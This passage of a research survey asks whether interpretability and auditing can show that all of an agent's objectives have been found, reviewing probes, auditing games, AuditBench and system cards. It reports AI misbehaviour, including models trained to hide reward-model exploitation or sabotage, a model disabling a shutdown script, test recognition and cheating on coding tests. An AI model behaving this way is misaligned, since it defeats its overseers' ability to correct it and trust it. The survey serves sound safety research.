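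Editing the channels for box and agent movement made the agent take a chosen alternative action 88.1% of the time, while editing the channels that hold the next action succeeded 99.7% of the time. The higher score is less informative because a channel that already holds the next action is almost the output, so editing it reveals very little about why the agent chose that action.

Neither paper reports what share of the agent's actions it explains. Taufeeque and colleagues could label 75 of the 96 channels (78%), but that is a share of the network's parts, not of its actions. The closest thing to a represented goal is a set of eight labeled channels that mostly mark where the targets are, though some also mark boxes or the agent. These eight were among the 37 channels whose removal had little effect, but that doesn't show they are unimportant, because the agent could see the targets again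 at every step. A more direct test would be to add a false target to those channels and see whether the agent plans to push a box there.

Chess makes the difference between a plan and a goal easier to see, because a network can represent a winning plan and play something else. The chess engine Leela Chess Zero combines a neural network with a search through possible moves. The part of the network that picks moves has 15 layers and about 109 million parameters, according to *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025). It takes a board position and gives a probability for every legal move, without searching.

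Jenner and colleagues (2024) found in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* that the network looks ahead in certain positions. They used 23,601 puzzles that the network solves and that have one clearly best line of play. Activations on the square where the player's following move would land had an unusually large effect on the choice of the current move, as did a single attention link between that square and the current move's destination. Probes could also predict the following move from the activations.

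Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, applied the network's output step to its intermediate layers to see which move it would have chosen at each depth. They found 8,648 puzzles of the same kind in which an intermediate layer picked the right move and the final layer picked another. The network still showed all the signs of look-ahead on these puzzles, with somewhat smaller causal effects. Most of the solutions involved a sacrifice, and the final layer usually picked a quieter move instead. When Sandmann and colleagues steered the network away from its preference for safe play, it solved 71.7% of these puzzles.

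A separate output of the network estimates who will win. In 97.0% of the puzzles with overridden solutions, this output rated the position after the right move above the one after the move the network chose. So the network contained the winning line and a correct comparison of the results, but neither determined its move. Someone who assumed that the network wants to win would mispredict these choices, even though researchers could find something like winning inside it.

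No one reported the share of moves that look-ahead explains. The network played the right move in 23,601 of the 32,249 puzzles in the two sets combined, or 73%. That could be a rough upper limit on the share for these puzzles, since the network may have solved some of them by recognizing patterns. We can't infer much from it about ordinary positions, because the researchers picked puzzles that are hard to solve without looking ahead.

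### Judging actions by the agent's own map

An agent that misreads its surroundings can take a wrong step while still pursuing its goal. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* tried to allow for this in evaluating GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight language model from OpenAI. The model received a maze as text and had to move one step at a time to a goal square.

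The researchers trained a small neural network to reconstruct the model's map of the maze from the model's activations just before it began to reason. The network predicted whether each square held a wall, open space, the agent or the goal. It was right for around 70% of squares, and for 75.7% on 11 × 11 grids, where a linear probe was right for only 39.1%. It found the true goal square at least 83% of the time, but also labeled several neighboring squares as the goal. Its single best guess was less than two steps from the true goal on average, even on the largest grids.

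They then worked out the best moves on the real map and on the map decoded from the agent. On average across five grid sizes, 86.9% of the agent's actions were optimal on the real map and 82.5% on the decoded map, so using the decoded map makes slightly fewer actions look goal-directed. However, 57.9% of the actions that were not optimal on the real map were optimal on the decoded one.

| Where the action was optimal | 7 × 7 grids | 15 × 15 grids | Average of five sizes |
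|---|---|---|---|
| Both maps | 89% | 66% | 74% |
| Real map only | 9% | 13% | 13% |
| Decoded map only | 1% | 13% | 8% |
| Neither | 1% | 8% | 5% |

(The paper also reports an "agreement" figure, which it defines as the share of actions that are optimal on both maps. It can't be that, because on 7 × 7 grids it is 91.5%, higher than the 90.1% that are optimal on the decoded map.)

If an action counts as goal-directed when it is optimal on either map, the share rises from 87% to 95%. This is the closest any of these studies comes to a coverage score, but it is probably too high. There are only four possible moves, and often two of them are optimal, so some mistakes would count as optimal by chance even on a map with the goal in the wrong place. Repeating the calculation with maps decoded from unrelated mazes would show how many mistakes are explained only by chance.

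The 13% of actions that fit only the real map are also a problem for the decoded map, because they suggest that the model had information the probe missed. The researchers think this happened partly because they reduced a blurry map to a single location each for the agent and the goal. When they allowed several candidate locations, the decoded maps fit more actions than the real map did. But if an action counts when it fits any candidate, adding candidates can't lower the score and may raise it. The model also kept reasoning about the maze after the point where the researchers read the map, so it could have corrected its mistakes.

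Evidence from editing is much weaker here. The researchers copied activations from a maze in which they had moved the agent or the goal. Copying one layer at a time never changed the model's action in 456 attempts. Copying all the layers at once did, but copying them all for the text of the maze is close to giving the model a different maze, so the change doesn't show that the model uses the map the probe decoded.

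Another experiment found behavior that the stated goal doesn't explain. The maze contained a key but no door to unlock. The model made the optimal move 97.2% of the time, but it picked up the key in 17% of its attempts, and 75% of its wrong moves went toward the key. These moves made up only about 2% of all its actions (75% of 2.8%), and some would have gone toward the key by chance. An attraction to keys could therefore affect about one attempt in six but barely lower a score based on the percentage of correct actions.

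### Features that restate the action

A representation that only encodes an action can also predict it without explaining it. This complicates the results in *Interpretable GOHR Agents via Sparse Autoencoders* (Tan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026). The agent in that paper plays the Game of Hidden Rules, where it must put nine objects into four buckets. One of two rules determines which shape goes in which bucket, and the agent learns which rule applies only by seeing whether the game accepts its moves. It often starts by trying one rule and switches to the other if the game rejects the move.

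Tan and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder on the agent's activations at the points where it chooses an object and a bucket. They selected latents that were at least 80% precise for a concept, such as "the agent chose bucket 2". When the concept applied, at least one of these latents was active 78.5% of the time for shapes and 100% of the time for buckets.

However, when any of the selected bucket latents was active, the agent had chosen the matching bucket only 51.3% of the time. The combined precision can be this low because the latents have different false positives. Suppose five latents are all active on the same 80 decisions where the agent chose the matching bucket, and each is also active on 20 decisions where it didn't, with no overlap between latents. Each latent is 80% precise, but the group is active on 80 matching and 100 non-matching decisions, so its precision is 44%.

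The shape and bucket concepts describe what the agent chose, not why. The training also rewarded the autoencoder for predicting the agent's outputs, which makes such latents more likely. One latent is more suggestive of a goal because it is active when the agent opens a game by putting a circle in bucket 1, a move that succeeds about half the time, as a test of one rule should. But Tan and colleagues report no edits or removals of latents, and their evidence for the strategy of testing and switching is qualitative. Nobody measured the share of actions explained, and the published figures don't let us calculate it.

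### Whether people can recognize the goal

Even a correct explanation is of limited use if its readers can't tell what the agent is trying to do. In *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) tested whether 100 participants could identify the goals of agents playing the video game Ms. Pacman. They trained four agents, rewarding one for eating dots, one for eating energy pills and ghosts, one for surviving, and one for losing a life as fast as possible. Participants saw a game situation with an explanation of an agent's decision and chose which of the four goals the agent had.

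| Explanation | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Video of the agent in a similar situation during training | 53.0% |
| Rewards the agent expects over the next 40 steps | 34.9% |
| Description of the agent's next action | 28.7% |
| Image of the parts of the screen that most affect the next action | 22.5% |

Guessing among the four goals would be correct 25% of the time. Only the video, which shows the agent's behavior rather than its internals, helped with every goal. The expected rewards helped mainly with the agent that tried to lose a life, probably because its rewards were the only negative ones, and accuracy for the other three goals was close to chance. With the image, the most popular answer was wrong for every goal.

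Participants were often overconfident, and their ratings of how well they understood an explanation did not correlate with their accuracy. When they were shown the description of the next action, their more confident answers were less likely to be right. A researcher's sense that an explanation makes an agent's goal clear may therefore be poor evidence that it does.

The study measured how many goals people identified, which can't be used to calculate how many actions the explanations accounted for. If guessing (25%) counts as 0% and perfect accuracy as 100%, the video's 53% accuracy becomes (53 − 25) / (100 − 25), or 37%. The task was also easier than finding an unknown objective, because people chose from a list that always included the right answer.

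## Finding objectives deliberately trained into language models

Nobody has a complete list of an ordinary language model's objectives, so nobody can count how many an audit misses. Researchers therefore train a known objective into a model and ask auditors who haven't been told about it to find it. The researchers can then count the misses, as they can with networks built around a known circuit. Such a model is called a model organism, and the exercise is called an auditing game.

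### A model that exploits reward models

The best-known auditing game comes from *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), by Samuel Marks and colleagues. The audited language model was trained to exploit flaws in reward models. A reward model predicts which responses people will prefer, and developers use its scores to train language models. If it gives high scores to responses with some irrelevant feature, a language model can learn to add that feature everywhere.

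*Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) describes how Marks and colleagues trained the model. They first trained it on invented documents about 52 biases of reward models, such as a preference for unnecessary decimal places or for responses that end with a movie recommendation. They then trained it to act on these biases and to conceal that it was doing so.

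A model could appear to have this objective by learning dozens of separate habits. To check for this, the researchers left five of the biases out of the later training. The model had read about these five, but training had never rewarded it for acting on them. If it acted on them anyway, it had probably learned something more general, like doing whatever reward models score highly. In the replication, which used Llama 3.3 70B, the model did exploit the held-out biases. Another version, which read the same documents but then learned only from examples of high-scoring responses, did not generalize to them.

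Four teams of people investigated the original model, and three found the objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). Their techniques included sparse autoencoders, and *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) attributes the teams' success to inspecting which features were active. Three successes in four attempts are consistent with a true success rate between about 19% and 99%, even for this one model.

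People can't play the same auditing game twice, so Anthropic had an AI agent play it, using tools to chat with the model, search its training data and examine its activations. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025), a single agent found the model's trained-in objective 13% of the time, and combining the findings of many agents raised this to 42%. Both the interpretability tools and the data search were key to finding the objective. Anthropic had used this game while developing the agent, so the agent might do worse on other models.

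### What interpretability added

Auditors could also get clues without looking inside the original model. Two indirect ways of prompting it revealed information about the biases in 1.2% and 11.4% of samples. At the lower rate, an auditor who read 100 samples would have about a 70% chance of seeing at least one clue, though they would still have to recognize it. In the replication, the same methods revealed almost nothing after the researchers trained the model not to confess.

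One sparse autoencoder feature was active wherever the replicated model exploited a bias, whether by adding decimal places or by urging people to vote, and also on the documents that described the biases. This suggests a shared mechanism behind the different behaviors. But the researchers already knew the objective when they looked, and the feature also responded to chemistry terms. They say they don't know whether the feature would have helped an auditing team.

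In the original game, the autoencoder had been trained on the invented documents. That is a problem if the game is meant to predict how well interpretability works on natural objectives, because nobody would know which documents to include. The replication avoided this by using an autoencoder made for the ordinary Llama model.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) uses a different tool, in which one copy of the model turns an activation into a text description and a second copy tries to reconstruct the activation from that text. Agents with this tool did better than the baselines at finding the cause of the misbehavior in Marks and colleagues' model, and could succeed without that model's training data. As with feature dictionaries, good reconstruction doesn't guarantee a true explanation. The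 descriptions explained 60% to 80% of the variance in the activations, but they sometimes included false details, such as a king whom the input text never mentioned.

### Detection rates in AuditBench

*AuditBench* contains 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviors. Some of these are closer to habits, like flattery, and others to objectives, like secret loyalty to a country. Sheshadri and colleagues trained four models with each behavior, implanting it with either example conversations or documents describing it, and then using one of two methods to train the model not to confess.

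An AI agent investigated every model 16 times with each set of tools. At the end of each run it made ten guesses, and the run succeeded if any of them was right.

| Tools | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat and the three best tools, each tested separately | 51.6% to 58.0% |
| Chat and summaries from an automated search for bad behavior | 30.9% |
| Chat and steering the model's activations toward honesty | 22.3% |

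The three best tools use a second AI model to write many varied prompts and collect the target's responses, and they don't use the target's activations. The five tools that use activations helped most on models that had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confessing, raising the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with the stronger training, they lowered it by 3 to 4 percentage points.

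Averaged over all tools, the success rate was 51.3% for the easiest kind of model and 22.2% for the hardest. On the hardest kind, nine of the twelve tools did worse than chat alone, and none improved on it by more than 2.1 points.

A miss in this benchmark can be the fault of the tool or of the agent, which sometimes failed to use relevant evidence that the tools found. One model had learned to cheat on programming tests by writing code that only handles the test cases. Autoencoder features pointed to the input and output formats of programming problems, but the agent kept asking generic questions about coding. In another case, features about AI governance led the agent to test the model's views on regulation, and it found the hidden behavior in 8 of 16 runs, up from 1 of 16 with chat alone.

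An auditor can also be marked wrong because the benchmark's description of a model is inaccurate. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 of the benchmark's smaller models, which are based on Qwen 3 14B, and only seven passed. To pass, a model had to show its documented behavior on more than half of the relevant prompts, and clearly more often than the untrained model. If a model rarely shows its documented behavior, an auditor who misses it may still have described the model fairly accurately.

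### What system cards claim

A system card describes a developer's tests of a new model. Anthropic's cards from 2026 include analyses of the models' internals. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic says it experimented with attribution graphs, sparse autoencoder features and activation oracles, which are models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Anthropic has also repeated its behavioral audits of a Claude model while suppressing the model's internal representations of being tested.

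The conclusions are mostly about particular actions and don't amount to a claim that Anthropic has found all of a model's objectives. In the summary of its card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic says that the model sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goals, and that interpretability analyses indicate it is aware that these actions are transgressive. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports that monitoring caught the model trying to get around restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of monitored responses. Anthropic says these attempts were aimed at completing the user's task, not at any independent goal, and it rates the overall alignment risk as very low. The card puts its analyses of the model's internals in a section on the reliability of the alignment assessment, apparently as a check on the behavioral tests.

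Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) point out in *Would this change your answer?* that the cards for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Mythos 5 use interpretability for questions whose answers nobody can check, such as whether a model suspected a test without saying so, and that the cards hedge most of these examples. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues could only check such findings indirectly. Their tool detected suspicion more often in test transcripts than in real use, and less often when they made the tests more realistic.

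An outside critique, *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, praises the card for openly stating its limits but argues that some of its verdicts are more confident than the methods justify. One concern is that most of the evaluators come from the same model family as the target, so they may agree because they share assumptions.

Anthropic has tested its whole auditing process on implanted behavior. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), a person working with an auditing agent identified all three models trained to sabotage the company and flagged neither of two harmless ones. The researchers conclude that their audit would catch a current Claude model that was overtly trying to sabotage Anthropic. They limit this conclusion to overt sabotage because they hadn't trained the saboteurs to hide what they were doing. The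 sample is also small. An audit that caught only 37% of such models would still catch three out of three about 5% of the time.

### Are implanted objectives like natural ones?

A detection rate from an auditing game applies to ordinary models only if objectives that arise naturally are about as easy to find as those trained in deliberately. The detection rate greatly affects how to interpret an audit that finds nothing. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a new model has a hidden objective, and auditors never raise a false alarm. A clean audit lowers that chance to about 5% if auditors would find such an objective 51.3% of the time, as in the easiest group of *AuditBench* models, but only to about 8% if they would find it 22.2% of the time, as in the hardest group.

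There is some evidence that implanted objectives resemble natural ones. Exploiting reward models is a known problem in real training, so the objective in Marks and colleagues' game is plausible. Some methods have also found both implanted and natural behaviors. One of Anthropic's agents found 7 of 10 implanted behaviors and also noticed unintended ones in Claude 4, including a tendency to drift into "spiritual bliss". But the agent's detection rate for natural behaviors is unknown, because nobody knows how many it missed.

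Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give another example from the audit of Claude Opus 4.6. An early version sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. Descriptions of its activations suggested that it was treating the user as a native Russian speaker, which led the researchers to faulty training data in which someone had translated the prompts but not the responses. This was a success on a natural behavior, but Karvonen and colleagues found that Claude Opus could guess the cause in each debugging case that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues published from a description of the behavior alone.

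There is stronger evidence that planted quirks are unlike natural ones. Szablewski and colleagues trained 61 small models with three harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food, using seven training methods. They matched how often models with the same quirk displayed it, so differences in detection should mostly reflect the training method. Activation oracles identified the quirk about 41% of the time on average. When the researchers built the quirk into a normal stage of training, which is closer to how a natural quirk would arise, the rate was about 11%. The tools generally worked best when they could compare the model with a version that lacked the quirk, but many real models have no such version.

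More realistic models aren't always harder to interpret, though. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) found that implanting a behavior often damages a model's general abilities. Across 19 models, the logit lens, which applies the model's final output step to an earlier layer, revealed the implanted behavior more clearly in those that had kept more of their general knowledge (a correlation of 0.76). Damage from training may therefore make detection rates too low for some tools, while unusually concentrated training data makes them too high. Discounting the published rates would not correct for both.

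Karvonen and colleagues studied natural behaviors with a system that looks for odd responses to real users' prompts, then edits the prompts to find the cause. For example, Gemma 3 27B misdescribed a function's range in 26 of 30 responses when the inputs were called "max" and "min", but in 1 of 30 when they were called "a" and "b". The researchers then asked another AI model to predict whether a given edit would change the behavior. Activation oracles, natural language autoencoders and sparse autoencoders had all helped in auditing games, but none improved these predictions.

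They suggest this is because implanted quirks are conspicuous. If a model has a secret word, the word may show up in its activations even when the prompt doesn't mention it. The cause of a natural behavior is often something in the prompt, like the name "max", so finding it among the active concepts reveals little. The tools usually detected both the cause and the behavior, but almost never the connection between them.

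This is good evidence that success on implanted quirks doesn't carry over to explaining natural behavior in general. It is weaker evidence about natural objectives, because the experiment changed the question as well as the origin of the behavior. The task was to predict the effect of renaming a variable rather than to discover a model's objective. An objective that a model pursues across many contexts might show up in its activations even when the prompt doesn't mention it, much as a secret word does. Nobody has a set of known natural objectives on which to test this.

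### After the first objective

Even if implanted and natural objectives were equally easy to find, success in these games would not show that an auditor had found everything. Each *AuditBench* model has one implanted behavior, and a run succeeds if one of ten guesses matches it. The agent doesn't have to work out which guess is right or whether there is anything else to find.

Suppose a model has three hidden objectives and an audit finds each one independently with probability 58%, the best rate in the benchmark. The audit would find at least one 93% of the time, but all three only 20% of the time. Auditors who found one could not tell from that alone whether two more remained.

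The implanted models don't provide a complete list of quirks to check against either. Sheshadri and colleagues didn't remove the quirks that Llama already had, so an agent may find a real problem that isn't in the answer key, and the benchmark would count that guess as wrong.

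## Can any score show that all objectives have been found?

No score directly measures whether the objectives found in an agent account for all of its goal-directed behavior. To claim that two known objectives account for all of it, researchers need an argument with five premises. If any premise is false, the agent may have an objective that nobody has found.

### The premises

1. The researchers decided which behavior they had to explain before they looked for objectives.
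2. The identified objectives reproduce that behavior through a mechanism the researchers can describe.
3. Nothing else in the agent contributes to the behavior, even when researchers knock out parts of the mechanism.
4. No rival set of objectives explains the behavior as well.
5. All of this also holds on inputs that nobody has tested.

No experiment can establish the first premise, but researchers can write down in advance which inputs they will use, how they will measure behavior, and how they will treat errors, habits and subgoals. The delivery robot's score in the earlier example depended heavily on such choices. A written plan prevents researchers from picking the most flattering rule after seeing the results, but it can still leave out the situations in which an objective matters.

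The second premise includes a mechanism because a list of objectives can fit an agent's behavior without describing anything inside the agent. In the earlier maze example, someone who knows whether the network represents the exit or the corner can predict what it will do when the exit moves.

The other three premises are claims that something does not exist, such as another contributing component, an equally good set of objectives, or an input on which the explanation fails. One counterexample refutes such a claim, but failing to find one proves the claim only if the search covered every possibility, which is rarely feasible. Even the indirect object circuit has too many subsets to knock out each one, and nobody can list every possible set of objectives.

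Small doubts about each premise also add up. If each had a 90% chance of being true, independently of the others, all five would be true only 59% of the time. For 95% confidence in the conclusion, each would need a probability of about 99%. (The premises aren't really independent, since one overlooked objective could make several of them false at once.)

The table gives a rough judgment of how strongly a good result on each measure supports a premise.

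| Measure | Premise | Support from a good result |
|---|---|---|
| Plan written before the search | Behavior chosen beforehand | Strong, if the plan covers errors, habits and subgoals |
| Loss recovered or faithfulness | Objectives reproduce the behavior | Weak, because errors can cancel and the score doesn't test what the components compute |
| Causal scrubbing | Objectives reproduce the behavior | Moderate, if the hypothesis is specific and the score is close to 100% |
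| Interchange interventions, as in Geiger and colleagues | Objectives reproduce the behavior; no rivals | Moderate with simple maps, almost none with unrestricted ones |
| Independence test of Shi and colleagues | Nothing else contributes | Weak, because a perfect backup can pass |
| Knocking out subsets of the mechanism | Nothing else contributes | Moderate, because researchers can't try every subset |
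| Goal-directedness scores | No rivals | Weak, because they depend on the candidates |
| Random test inputs | Untested inputs | Strong for the average on similar inputs, none for other kinds |
| Search for the worst inputs | Untested inputs | Weak if it finds nothing, though one failure would be decisive |
| Formal proof | Untested inputs | Strong, but so far only for small networks or small regions of inputs |

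The premise about rivals has the least support, because researchers can compare only the rivals they have thought of.

### An agent with two objectives

Suppose a delivery robot can move in four directions, and researchers record its choice in each of 10,000 states. In 9,900 of them, it takes the best step toward the delivery address. In the other 100, it takes the best step toward a particular shop, and nobody knows why.

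Researchers who know only about deliveries predict the robot's move correctly in all 9,900 delivery states. In the 100 shop states, the best step toward the address matches the robot's move about a quarter of the time, which adds 25 correct predictions. The total is 9,925 out of 10,000, or 99.25%. If random guessing counts as 0%, the score is (99.25 − 25) / (100 − 25), or 99%. On either scale, the delivery objective seems to explain nearly all of the robot's behavior.

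Scoring groups of states separately can expose the shop objective. If the robot visits the shop only in the evening, and 500 of the states are evening states, the delivery objective predicts 425 of those correctly, so it scores 85% in the evening and 100% for the rest of the day. If the researchers had instead grouped the states by parcel weight, the shop states might have been spread evenly across the groups, and every group would have scored 99.25%.

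Trying many groupings helps, but it also produces false alarms. Suppose another robot has no second objective and makes a random mistake 1% of the time. If researchers divide its 10,000 states into 500 groups of 20, about eight groups will contain two or more mistakes by chance and score 90% or lower.

The researchers could also look for the states where their prediction is worst. The first robot departs from the delivery prediction in about 75 states, so a random sample of 400 has a 95% chance of including at least one. Recognizing that these departures serve an objective is harder. To check, the researchers could use half of the 75 states to guess the robot's objective and the other half to test the guess. The shop objective would predict all of the 37 or so test moves. If the departures were random mistakes, spread evenly over the three wrong directions, a guess would match only about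 12.

This works because the shop matters in some of the 10,000 states. If the robot goes to the shop only during a power cut, and the test states include no power cuts, they contain no evidence of the shop objective. A search that generates new states might find one with a power cut, but many searches make small changes and keep those that bring the agent closer to failing. If the shop objective has no effect until the power goes out, no small change will seem better than another.

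A third test removes the delivery objective and measures whether the remaining behavior is goal-directed. Suppose the researchers erase the delivery address, and the robot then moves at random in the 9,900 delivery states but still heads for the shop in the other 100. A fully predictable choice among four actions scores 2 bits on MacDermott and colleagues' measure, so the robot scores 2 bits in each shop state. But its goal-directedness toward the shop averages only 0.02 bits over all 10,000 states, so removing the known objective doesn't solve the problem of averaging.

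The test is much more sensitive if the delivery objective normally overrides the shop objective. Erasing the address might then let the robot head for the shop from everywhere, which could raise the average to 2 bits.

This test can also fail if the two objectives share components. The robot may use one route planner for both deliveries and the shop. If the researchers remove the planner, the robot moves at random everywhere, and they may wrongly conclude that deliveries were its only objective. Erasing just the address avoids this mistake, as long as the robot stores it separately from the planner.

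Removing the address can also suggest an objective that isn't there. For example, the robot might have a second copy of the address, or its planner might treat a blank address as the corner of the map and send the robot to a place it never sought before. Researchers can check for both errors by looking at where the robot goes and whether the intact robot ever goes there for its own sake.

### A ratio of two goal-directedness scores

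The ratio calculated earlier for CliffWorld could serve as a single score for the share of goal-directedness that the identified objectives explain:

$$R = \frac{\text{MEG}_{U_{\text{known}}}(\pi)}{\text{MEG}_{\mathcal{U}}(\pi)},$$

where $U_{\text{known}}$ is a utility function for the identified objectives and $\mathcal{U}$ is a wider class that contains it. The ratio is an ad hoc construction from MacDermott and colleagues' two scores, not an established measure.

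In the example, suppose the three wrong directions are equally bad for deliveries. The best prediction then gives the delivery step a probability of 0.9925 and each other step 0.0025, so the numerator is

$$2 + 0.9925 \log_2 0.9925 + 0.0075 \log_2 0.0025 \approx 1.92 \text{ bits}.$$

A utility function that rewards making deliveries in most states and going to the shop in the right 100 states predicts every move and scores 2 bits. The ratio is 1.92/2, or 96%.

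This ratio is lower than the 99% from counting correct predictions because logarithms penalize confident mistakes more. But the ratio is still an average, so it would be above 99.9% if the robot went toward the shop in only one of the 10,000 states.

The choice of the wider class causes more problems. If every candidate concerns only parcels and addresses, the ratio may be 100% because nothing in the class can represent the shop. If the class includes the robot's movements, some candidate will fit even the robot's random mistakes, and the ratio will be too low. As in CliffWorld, the ratio can also be too high if the search misses the best candidate, or too low if a narrower version of the same goal fits better.

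If an agent has several identified objectives, $U_{\text{known}}$ must also specify how the agent trades them off. A researcher who finds the right objectives but gets the trade-off wrong will get a low ratio. MacDermott and colleagues point out that if the agent follows instructions, the instruction must also be one of the variables that the utility function can depend on. Otherwise the agent's objectives will seem to change when its instructions do.

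The scores also depend on where the agent spends its time. MacDermott and colleagues note that two almost identical policies can have arbitrarily different scores if they choose different actions in the starting state, because that one choice can lead them to different parts of the environment. Researchers also can't compute the scores from records of past behavior alone. They need to run other policies in the same environment, which would be difficult for a system that deals with real customers.

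The earlier result about intermediate variables helps with long-term objectives. Researchers can find evidence of a distant aim without following an agent for years, as long as they measure every variable through which its actions could affect the outcome.

MacDermott and colleagues also hope to use utility functions that depend on a network's hidden activations, which would connect the measure to interpretability. This would need care because activations close to the output may already encode the chosen action, which would make the score trivially high.

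### Whether completeness is a sensible aim

Because the full argument requires so much, some researchers think it is better to judge interpretability by what it helps people do. Ryan Greenblatt and Buck Shlegeris argued for this in *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?* (2023), a written dialogue with Neel Nanda. They urged him to choose projects that were immediately useful or tested the field's central hopes, and to compare the results with other methods' results. One suggested test was to train a model to use a sad tone whenever a text contains incorrect code, then see whether interpretability could reveal the trigger.

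They argued, in part, that an explanation with a high percentage may cover only what weaker models can already do, as with the GPT-4 dictionary. By one rough estimate in the dialogue, an explanation of GPT-4 that recovered less than 98% of its loss, measured from a baseline of simple word statistics, would perform no better than GPT-3.5. An explanation that recovered 90% might therefore cover only abilities that nobody worries about.

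They also doubted that even a 100% explanation would rule out scheming (deceptive alignment), because the explanation might be an enormous program whose steps are each understandable but interact in ways nobody foresees. The dialogue's skeptical side therefore thought interpretability was unlikely to shift the odds against scheming by more than a factor of ten. For someone who started at 10%, a tenfold shift would lower the probability to about 1%.

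As the dialogue acknowledges, practical tests that use a purpose-built scheming model don't give a reliable detection rate. If the builders are limited to simple training methods, the model may be easier to detect than a real schemer. If they can use any method, they can design the model to defeat the tools, including tools that would have caught a real schemer.

Nanda replied that a partial explanation could be enough if the differences that matter for safety are concentrated in a few places. But he was pessimistic about listing every feature in a model to show that none is deceptive, which he thought would take something like 99.9% coverage. In the comments on the dialogue, John Wentworth suggested looking for small sets of variables that almost completely determine some part of a model's behavior, so that researchers could rule out everything else without understanding it. Rohin Shah answered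 that the field was already trying to do this, and that sparse explanations don't reach 99% of loss recovered even on pieces of behavior.

By 2025, Nanda's team at Google DeepMind no longer aimed to reverse-engineer models completely. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) recommends choosing a problem that matters for safety, then measuring progress on a "proxy task", a related task that researchers can carry out on current models. The team had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders and came to regret judging them by reconstruction and sparsity, because they didn't know what a lower but nonzero error implied about what an autoencoder could do. They learned more from proxy tasks. For example, they had expected classifiers built from a few autoencoder latents to work better on unfamiliar data, but found this was mostly false. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) similarly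 found that adding autoencoders to simpler classification methods didn't consistently improve results.

The team's best argument is that incomplete understanding has already solved real problems. Anthropic's existing alignment tests found no misaligned behavior in Claude Sonnet 4.5, because the model had become better at recognizing tests. Researchers subtracted a direction associated with this recognition from the model's activations, and the measured rate of misaligned behavior rose to about 8%. They did this without explaining most of what the model computes.

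In another of their cases, Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving math problems in an environment that would shut it down before it finished. It sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even when asked to allow the shutdown. This could have been a sign of an objective to keep running. The team read the model's written reasoning and concluded that the cause was confusion about which instruction took priority. When the prompt said that shutdown came first, the model always complied.

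This is good evidence against one suspected objective in one environment, but it doesn't show that there are no others. A model might comply here and still resist shutdown when something else is at stake. The post itself warns that a method can succeed on a proxy without achieving the real goal, as with a lie detector that recognizes only explicit thoughts about lying.

Nanda seems comfortable with leaving gaps. Rob Wiblin's summary of a 2025 interview with him says that detecting 90% of a model's concepts 90% of the time should help, if other techniques fill in the rest. For a claim about all objectives, the share of concepts detected matters more than how often the tools detect them. Repeated checks could catch a concept that the tools miss only a tenth of the time. But if the tools can never detect the other 10% of concepts, repeated checks won't help find an objective that depends on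 one of them.

Leo Gao, lead author on the GPT-4 dictionary study, defends the larger goal of full understanding in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025). He compares the pragmatic approach to debugging a program by printing a few values at a time. A real debugger can reveal many wrong assumptions at once, including ones the programmer didn't know they were making. Gao thinks full understanding would be most valuable when behavior can't distinguish two hypotheses, as with scheming. He also expects it to carry over better to future systems, because people who know why a method works can better predict when it will stop working.

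Gao accepts that nobody has a watertight definition of full understanding, but he doesn't think this is what holds the field back. The strictest measures researchers can devise give every existing method a score of exactly zero, so methods can improve a lot before flaws in the measures matter. He cites his team's recent circuits, which explain behaviors about as complex as indirect object identification with around six neurons and attention channels. For comparison, each head in the original indirect object identification circuit has 64 channels. His team's test was also slightly stricter, because it took replacement means from all the pretraining text, not just from prompts for the task. However, these circuits come from models the team trained to be interpretable, and Gao only guesses that the method will extend to existing models.

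A commenter replied that full understanding is unattainable, because answering even one question about a model with certainty requires showing that no hidden structure elsewhere in the model would change the answer. Self-repair and components that oppose the right answer also make this difficult in practice. The commenter saw little reason to call the work ambitious if researchers settle for strong but imperfect evidence.

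Another commenter gave what may be the best reason to keep trying. Pragmatic methods usually find a warning signal that developers then use to improve their models, which can favor models that hide the signal. A deeper understanding might let developers correct the cause instead, and the commenter thought it might also be harder for a model to evade. Even an incomplete understanding could have these advantages, so the argument supports Gao's research more than it supports any claim that researchers have found everything.

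Some researchers disagree about what the parts of a model are, and they would have to settle this before they could count its objectives. In the comments on the 2023 dialogue, Lucius Bushnaq imagines a network that draws animals using fifty quantities, such as furriness and tail length. A sparse autoencoder might find one latent for "giraffe" and another for "elephant", although the part of the network that does the drawing uses only those quantities. A sparse autoencoder's dictionary could similarly list "deliver to number 12" and "deliver to number 14" as separate objectives of a robot that has only one.

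Nanda disagreed with Bushnaq about how to interpret such results, but both contributed to *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), a paper with more than 20 authors. Treating these questions as open problems lets people with different views work on them without first agreeing on whether complete understanding is possible. But a company deciding whether to release a model can't wait for the answers, so it needs to know how much to rely on the evidence it already has.

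Barez and colleagues treat the ambitious and pragmatic programs as two of six orientations, each with its own assumptions and trade-offs. They regard mechanistic interpretability as one safety method among many, and they list false confidence from partial or incorrect understanding as one of its risks. They also discuss combining behavioral tests with studies of a model's internals, which is sensible when neither is complete.

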